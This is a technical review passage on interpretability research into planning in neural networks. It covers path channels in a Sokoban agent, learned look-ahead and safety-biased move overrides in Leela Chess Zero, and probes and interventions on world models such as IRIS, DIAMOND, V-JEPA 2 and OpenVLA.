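In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in a network of the same design. They edited single moves in difficult standard levels. They raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value and set its scores for the other directions to zero, instead of adding a fixed vector.

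| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |

In the last column, an edit counts as successful if the box or agent could be sent in any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. For boxes, this success rate is much higher than the average because the network tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. The team suspects the network resisted because they edited only the current square, so the rest of the memory still contradicted the edit.

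The two sets of results are compatible if the box plan usually determines where the agent walks. In an ordinary level, many of the agent's moves are pushes, and changing the agent's planned direction has little effect while the box plan stays the same. In the levels with two paths, the agent was choosing how to walk to the boxes, which is when the plan for its own movement should matter most. Bush and colleagues also blocked the whole short path at every step, a much larger change than editing one move.

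The bottom row shows another feature that is decodable but has little effect when edited. A probe could identify the next box about as well as the agent's next direction, but editing the feature it reads seldom changed which box came next.

### Plans improve with extra time

If the network uses its ticks to search for a route, more ticks should give better plans. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior increasingly well at all three layers.

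Another set of levels has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. This increase would be expected if the plan has to grow backward along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

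The agent solved none of 200 similar levels without extra time. The researchers added a direction vector at the corridor's entrance, as if the plan already extended back to that point. With this edit at layer 2, the agent solved many of the levels. A second edit, for pushing the first box out of the way, did no better than random vectors at layer 2 but was the more successful of the two edits at layer 3.

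Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs reward. The F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 points at the same stage of other episodes. Making the agent wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent therefore seems to use most circles to gain time to plan.

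Bush and colleagues found that the plans and the benefit from extra time appeared together in training. They saved the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the two concepts, the more additional levels the network solved when it had five waiting steps. Many abilities improve together in early training, so this correlation is fairly weak evidence by itself. The saved versions whose decoded plans improved most during the waiting steps also tended to solve the most additional levels, which is a more specific result.

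### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues looked at the decoded plans in four kinds of unfamiliar level, with five examples of each:

- **Extra boxes and targets.** With five or six of each instead of four, the network still formed routes connecting them.
- **No agent on the board.** Routes still formed, although in some levels they later disappeared.
- **A wall that appears.** When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network replaced it with another route.
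- **A wall that disappears.** When this opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in two.

The plans that did not change show that the network does not always keep looking for better routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as complete. The probes generally still gave sensible readings on boards that neither the probes nor the network had trained on. But the examples were few and handmade, and the team did not measure how well the plans predicted the agent's moves in these levels.

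To test the network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage, which accepts only one board size, with small probes that read the next action from layer 3. The probes agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. It also solved simple zig-zag levels up to 15×15, but failed at 16×16 and above however long it waited. The plan readings alone did not explain this limit.

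### The circuit that extends plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) finds that individual channels already represent the plan, so probes are unnecessary. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. The paper classifies 59 of the 96 channels across the three layers as *path channels*, including 20 for box movements and 10 for agent movements. Some represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

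To test this classification, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to the latest observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels.

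Editing the path channels changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along the probes' directions. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation but not a causal one, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is convincing for agent moves but too strong for boxes, where the margins of error overlap and the probe's edits usually worked.

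The channels also made it possible to read the planning procedure from the network's weights. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, where the next push can begin. In simplified form, the "box right" value $r_i$ at square $i$ of a row changes with each update as

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + a\,r_{i-1} + b\,r_{i+1} + e_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights and $e_i$ is a signal from the objects at that square. The term with $a$ extends a route forward from a box, and the term with $b$ extends it backward from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights *plan-extension kernels*. Weaker ones connect channels for different directions and let a route turn a corner. Together they make up part of a world model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position.

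At a wall, $e_i$ is negative, which stops the route. The same weights carry the negative value back along the route and erase the route, so another can replace it. When the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive in one level, the plan went straight through the wall. Where two routes start from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. After the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

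This mechanism is relevant to whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. In 2024 the team thought, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could not find a value assigned to each plan. In the circuit they later found, the strength of a route's activations largely serves as that value.

It also led to the prediction that if the network keeps whichever route first connects with enough strength, it should prefer shorter routes only because they usually connect sooner. The team tested this by starting the network with two partial routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The test used a single level and an artificial starting state, but an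 observer who had only seen the agent take short routes would probably have wrongly predicted that it would choose the shorter route in the first case.

The circuit also explains the failures on large boards. The activations fade as a route gets longer, and the training levels never required very long routes. When the team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, without retraining, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and another design up to 40×40. To illustrate, suppose each one-square extension passes on 80% of the signal. After 15 squares, $0.8^{15}$, or about 4%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. With a larger factor, the activations could become chaotic and the plan could get stuck in a loop. In the illustration, a factor above 1.25 would make the signal grow with every square.

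The team also found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four other networks trained from different starting weights. But their account does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, and the team could not identify why.

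## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the result

Editing the Sokoban network's plan usually changed the route the agent took. Researchers have also found thousands of chess positions in which a network represents the winning line and this representation affects its output, but the network still plays a different move.

### Choosing a move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network gives the search a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The move probabilities are a policy, and Leela can play without the search by always choosing the most probable move. It then needs only one pass through the network per move and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Without the search, any look-ahead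 has to happen inside the network's layers.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and roughly 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the *target square*.

### Patching one square at a time

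Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network's choice of move depends on later moves. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a record of the best play by both sides. They counted each player's moves separately, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

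A network can solve many puzzles with rules of thumb, so the team discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because it might not have represented the best line. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

The team then needed a corrupted version of each puzzle for activation patching. They made many small random changes to the board, such as adding or removing one piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change probably matters because of consequences later in the line that the weaker network misses.

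The researchers copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, since the two runs initially differ only there. In late layers, the first move's target square had the largest effect because it directly determines that move's score. Between these stages, the third move's target square became unusually important, and patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

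In the example, the third move's target square is h4, where the rook will deliver checkmate. The second move's squares had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the opponent's best reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it may not make the first move look worse.

### How information about the third move reaches the first

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, something must carry information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, units that move information between squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and in L12H12 the weight that brings information from the third move's target to the first move's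 target was often large.

Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head therefore carries specific information about the line, although in most puzzles the network does not depend heavily on this weight.

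Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. By inspecting attention patterns, the team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The team blocked information flowing out of that square in the heads for the matching piece, but left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

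The team also trained a probe with the same structure as an attention weight. If $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, the probe estimates

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\big),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices and the softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. Accuracy for the third move's target reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

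Together, the probe and the interventions indicate that the network represents a future move and uses it. But they cover only puzzles the network solved, and only one line of play in each. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third move lands on a different square. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

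The results depended strongly on puzzle type. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but not in the other three-move types, and no head stood out in 122 or 123 puzzles. In the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, the first two moves shared a target square 83% of the time, compared with 47% before filtering. Their averages therefore mostly describe positions where the player gives up a piece.

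Cruz found the same ranking of patterns for third and fifth moves, and less clearly for seventh moves. A future move mattered most when the two moves before it shared a target square, and least when it landed on the same square as the move just before it. He takes this as a sign that the network reuses similar mechanisms at different depths. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead, because patching its target square had only a small effect and probes for it did little better than probes on a random network. Probes could identify the opponent's moves accurately, but patching their squares had no clear direct effect unless one of the player's own moves shared the square.

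To study alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where the network had no clear preference between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all his conditions. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but Cruz says he cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

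### Puzzles the network solves and then forgets

Jenner and colleagues had excluded the puzzles Leela got wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that a middle layer already favored the winning move in many of these puzzles.

A *logit lens* converts the activations at any layer into move probabilities. It sets the outputs of all later layers to zero, keeps the rescaling steps between layers, and passes the result to the network's normal move-scoring stage. Unlike a probe, it has no parameters to train, so it cannot learn to solve puzzles itself. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read after layer 10 reached a rating of 1082, those after layer 13 reached 1670, and the complete network reached 2268.

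A *forgotten puzzle* is one whose correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. The table shows an example, a mate in two for Black.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 with check (correct) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 with check | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
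| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The complete network plays queen to c8, a quiet move that loses. The correct move already leads at layer 0, which is too early for look-ahead and probably reflects a simple preference for captures and checks. A correct move at an intermediate layer is therefore not enough to show that look-ahead found it. The change at layer 12 is more interesting because the other capture nearly disappears there, and that layer contains L12H12.

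For the main tests, Sandmann and colleagues applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier correct moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

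### Testing whether look-ahead still runs

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check.

| Test | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's target square | Large effect in middle layers | Same pattern, somewhat smaller effect |
| Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
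| Highest probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |

Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the correct answer in the intermediate layers. The test used the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the head's other weights. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a layer 13 head raised the share to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. Look-ahead clearly runs in most forgotten puzzles, but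 in more than half of those tested, something simpler could still have produced the correct answer at layer 13.

In these tests, a component can be "causally important" because it affects a continuous measure such as log odds, even if the effect is too weak to determine the move. In this example, zeroing the L12H12 weight lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a large drop in log odds, but the correct move was already much less likely than the network's top choice.

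### A preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the final MLP must have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned *prior*, a general preference that is usually right in the games the network trained on. They looked for a preference for safety because quiet moves often replaced sacrifices.

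They measured safety with formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose evaluation consists of readable terms such as king safety and threats. If a move $m$ changes a term by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives the move probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, then the layer's preference for that term is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines, early and middle layers favored moves that threaten the opponent. Late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

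To test whether this shift causes the errors, the team steered the network against it. For each term, they used ordinary positions again to find the direction in the activations that most increases the output's preference for that term. They then pushed the activations of all 64 squares along or against that direction. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. It let the network solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. Steering along random directions did much worse.

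On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. These figures imply that about 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles for which no layer had a solution to recover. Steering therefore not only removes an override but also makes the network more likely to play attacking moves, which helps because the answer to a puzzle is so often a sacrifice, a capture or a check. The change to the activations was also large, about half the length of a typical activation vector.

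Two further results support the explanation that a prior overrides the solution. First, the safety terms mostly worked better than one would predict from how well they distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, so steering did not simply favor certain types of move. Second, the team steered at layer 2 and tracked the effect through later layers. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual path through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The gain should have appeared earlier if steering had mainly helped the network find new solutions. A preference for safety therefore probably causes many of the errors, though the team has not identified the circuit that implements it.

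They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a related error in a newer Leela network. In a position with a checkmate in one, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this preference to too much weight on defensive considerations around the pawn on g2. The parallel is loose, because this is a single position and the pawn capture also gives check.

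### Why training left the override in place

During training, Leela's search examines many continuations, and the policy learns to give each move a probability equal to its share of the search's visits. If the search also missed the solutions to forgotten puzzles, the network would be imitating it correctly. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. It gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training target would therefore have been right, but the network most likely never encountered these positions during training.

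The search succeeds partly because it can evaluate the position after the winning move. In forgotten puzzles, the network's estimated chance of winning averages only 21.6% before that move and 75.6% after it, so the network's own evaluation does not detect most of these wins in advance.

The final layer is still useful overall. The team compared the normal engine with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13.

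| Positions the search may examine | Forgotten, normal | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, normal | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The normal engine's values in the first row are 0% and 100% by definition. Without search, the final layer drops the correct answer from first place in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but raises it to first place in about 5,500 solved ones. Training would therefore have favored keeping what this layer does, even in difficult tactical positions. With enough search, the engine recovers from nearly all the errors.

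### Predicting the move from the mechanism

Predicting that the network will play the winning move its look-ahead mechanism supports would fail on 27% of the combined set of solved and forgotten puzzles. In most of these failures, the mechanism is present and raises the probability of the correct move, but the final choice also depends on how strongly other parts of the network favor a safer move. The tests of look-ahead on solved puzzles could not have revealed this, because they included only positions where look-ahead and the final choice agreed.

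A better forecast would have to estimate when the preference for safety determines the move. One clue is whether the solution involves a sacrifice. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve one, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. Combined with the steering results, these figures imply that the network forgets the solution in about 10% of the sacrifice puzzles that some layer solves, and about 3% of the others. Knowing about this preference therefore helps to identify riskier positions, but predicting an error for every sacrifice would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Predicting individual moves would require measuring the strength of both influences in each position, before the final layer combines them.

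## Learned simulators and value functions: what predicts and what decides

In the chess and Sokoban networks, the same network looks ahead and chooses the move. Other agents have a separate network that simulates the environment. Researchers may find where this simulator represents a ball's position, and even change the simulator's forecast by editing that representation, without learning anything about how the agent chooses its actions.

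### From a prediction to an action

A learned simulator takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. Some agents train a policy on experience that the simulator generates, then choose actions with the policy alone. Others plan with the simulator at every decision, testing many sequences of actions in it and carrying out the one with the highest predicted reward.

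If the policy acts alone, editing the simulator's forecasts cannot change its actions unless the policy trains again on the altered experience. If the agent plans, an edit changes the action only if it changes which action sequence ranks first. Suppose two sequences have predicted rewards of 3 and 5, and an edit adds 2 to both. The predictions become 5 and 7, but the agent still chooses the second sequence.

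Estimates of future reward have the same property. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ splits into

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward expected if the agent follows its usual policy, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better or worse the action is than that. Only $A$ determines which action is best. The number of rewards left in a game, for example, may have a large effect on $V$ and hardly any on $A$.

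An intervention therefore needs two scores, one for the change in predictions and one for the change in action probabilities. Prediction accuracy and decision quality can also diverge during training. Smolyanskiy (2026) trained a simulator for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and ran a planner with versions saved at different points in training. The simulator's prediction error kept falling long after the planner's performance had collapsed.

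### IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two simulators trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4×4 grid, and a 10-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, gradually removing noise from a random image. After training, the agents built on both simulators choose actions using the policy alone.

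Zhang fitted linear probes to 10,000 frames per game, taking the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the best results for Breakout as $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains. A negative value means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
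| Simulator with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Only the ball's position is good evidence that the simulators learned something, because the paddle and the score are just as easy to read from the pixels. In IRIS, most of this learning happened before the transformer, since probes on the part that produces the tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. In DIAMOND, the ball was easiest to read at the narrowest stage of the network. At a later stage, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a probe with hidden layers scored 0.91, so the information was still there in a nonlinear form. Both simulators encoded the ball better in Pong, where linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

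Zhang then shifted IRIS's layer 5 activations along each probe's direction while the model predicted Breakout frames, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The correlation between the strength of the shift and the divergence was at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the simulator uses these features. This is weak evidence, because almost any direction could produce a correlation that high. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength along any direction that affects the output, and evenly spaced strengths have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares. Zhang gives no results for random directions.

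The sizes of the effects are more informative. At the same strength, the paddle direction produced a divergence of 0.033 and the ball directions about 0.002. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle, but the activations may also vary by different amounts along the paddle and ball directions, which would make the same shift relatively large for one and small for the other.

Zhang also found that the four most selective of the transformer's 40 attention heads concentrated on different regions of the screen. This suggests that the heads have different roles but does not show what each one contributes. In another test, Zhang replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average or a random token. All three replacements gave nearly the same ranking of the tokens by importance. In Breakout, the most important token covered the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about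 half of the predicted tokens.

These interventions measure only the simulator's predictions, not an agent's actions. The two can depend on different information. For example, a simulator has to track the score to draw the next frame correctly, but a player can return the ball without knowing the score. To test the agent, Zhang would have to train a policy on frames from the edited simulator and compare its moves with those of the original policy.

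### Changing the scene in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond, earning a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. Like the CoinRun agent, it has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The team changed only one part of the agent's observation, then recorded the critic's estimate, $V$.

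Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The team took 3,483 situations from just before the agent first mined a diamond and made four versions of each, one for every combination of the diamond and the pickaxe being present or absent. If the critic merely associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise its estimate even when the agent could not mine it.

| Expected result | Share of situations |
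|---|---|
| Estimate is highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 95.6% |
| Estimate is highest with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 87.7% |
| Estimate is higher for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the estimate in both an early and a late scene | 89.1% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water reserves are both low | 82.3% |

Random estimates would pass the diamond test only 25% of the time, so the critic does respond to the combination of diamond and pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model. In the diamond test, however, the reward was one move away, so the result shows only that the critic recognizes which combinations come just before a reward, not that it predicts how the world will change.

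The inventory result is probably an example of a feature that affects $V$ more than the choice of action. When the inventory is full, the agent has already collected most of the rewards, whatever it does next. The critic relies on this so heavily that its estimate is usually lower for a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than for the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. The agent still made a pickaxe in every evaluation episode, because making one earns a reward and the estimate falls only afterwards.

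The critic's estimates may still be related to the agent's behavior. The agent ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava, and in 71.8% of those the estimate was negative just beforehand. In Crafter, losing health reduces the reward but dying in lava carries no penalty, so an agent with few rewards left to collect can do better by dying. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and mined diamonds more often. This links the behavior to the reward, but they did not test whether changing the estimate changes the action. They could have tested this with the same edited scenes, for instance by checking whether the actor becomes less likely to try mining a diamond when the pickaxe is missing.

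### What the training objective keeps

Many simulators learn to compress each frame and reconstruct it, with a loss such as $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the real and reconstructed pixels. A 4-pixel ball makes up about 0.1% of a 64×64-pixel frame, so a moving background can contribute far more to the loss than the ball, even though the game depends on the ball.

MuZero, a program that Google DeepMind developed to play board games and Atari, learns its simulator without reconstructing anything. For each of the next $K$ steps, the simulator predicts the reward $r$, the value $v$ and the move probabilities $p$ that a search would produce:

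$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell(\hat{r}_k, r_k) + \ell(\hat{v}_k, v_k) + \ell(\hat{p}_k, p_k)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of each prediction. A simulator trained on reward and value alone omits the last term. If two situations lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does, such a simulator can represent them identically at no cost, even if they look completely different.

However, this loss does not penalize the simulator for keeping irrelevant information, so a probe may still find the background color. It also favors keeping features that affect only $V$, and it allows a stand-in, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, to replace the real cause of reward. Training on reward and value narrows what a simulator needs to represent, but researchers still have to test which features affect decisions.

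*TurboSens*, a simulated jet engine, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of training because its true state is known. The engine wears out slowly, while dirt builds up on its parts and hides the wear. The agent receives noisy sensor readings and can clean the engine. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* reports that an agent trained on reward kept track of the dirt, which it had to react to, and discarded information about the wear. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) network, trained to predict its own representation of missing observations instead of the raw data, recovered the wear better but ignored the dirt.

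The researchers trained the network on prediction first, then froze it and trained a policy on top. This agent earned as much reward as one trained on reward throughout, and the wear was easier to decode from its network. Better information about wear therefore didn't increase reward on this task, though it might on another.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) tries to sort the contents of a simulator trained by reconstruction. It converts the simulator's representation into four groups of numbers and trains two of them to predict reward. When only the background of a scene was changed, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in two tasks fell in the groups that the reward predictor does not use. In the original representation, the corresponding parts contained 44% and 46% of the change, close to an even split.

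A planner using the new representation also did somewhat better. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert, its average score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants. Extra training without the four groups did not help. But the planner using the new representation did worse on all three variants with a new maze layout, and no better than random play in new environments. Jha and colleagues did not test whether reward-relevant information stays out of the other two groups.

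### Interventions on V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta that uses the same kind of predictive training. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction of a rolling ball's motion in its activations. A linear probe could read the motion direction from about a third of the way through the network. Editing the activations along one probe's direction left the decoded motion direction more than 80° from the target. Editing along all the mutually perpendicular probe directions they could find at layer 8 reduced the error to less than 0.5°. Motion direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at this depth, so a failed edit along one of them would be weak evidence that the network doesn't use motion direction.

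Joseph and colleagues also blocked short-range attention in the layers where the direction first becomes readable. When they blocked it over time, a probe that distinguishes physically possible videos from impossible ones dropped from 78.3% to 51.9% accuracy, close to guessing, but the ball's direction remained readable with an $R^2$ of 0.83. When they blocked shorter ranges in both space and time, the $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while the probe's accuracy fell only to 61.7%. In both cases the network recognized ordinary images almost as well as before, so the blocking had not simply broken it.

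*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports that removing the motion subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. This comparison is especially important because the subspace covers 57% of the network's dimensions.

These experiments show how the video model represents motion and which parts of that representation its later stages depend on, but they involve no agent. V-JEPA 2 can be used for planning with an added network that predicts the effects of actions, so researchers could repeat the same interventions in that system and record which action it chooses.

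### OpenVLA and other robot policies

OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how the network's encoding of the scene would change over the next steps. Probes on its middle layers did better than probes on the encoding itself, reaching an $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.67 for changes over 30 steps. The team could not test whether OpenVLA uses this information, because they had averaged the activations over all positions in the image.

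Even the readings may be less accurate than they seem. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read a drawer's position from OpenVLA's activations, with an average error of 3.9 mm. In ordinary runs, the drawer and the robot arm move together. When the team varied them independently, the error rose to 75.9 mm, and moving the drawer by 100 mm changed the reading by only about 15 mm on average. The probe probably relied on the arm and other cues that normally change with the drawer's position.

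Some interventions on OpenVLA do change its actions. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that activating a few neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow" changed how high and how fast a robot moved. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared six kinds of equal-sized edits at OpenVLA's layer 31, including edits along random directions. None moved the success rate outside the unedited network's margin of error. These results are compatible because a robot can move more slowly and still finish its task, and because layer 31 is only one place to intervene.

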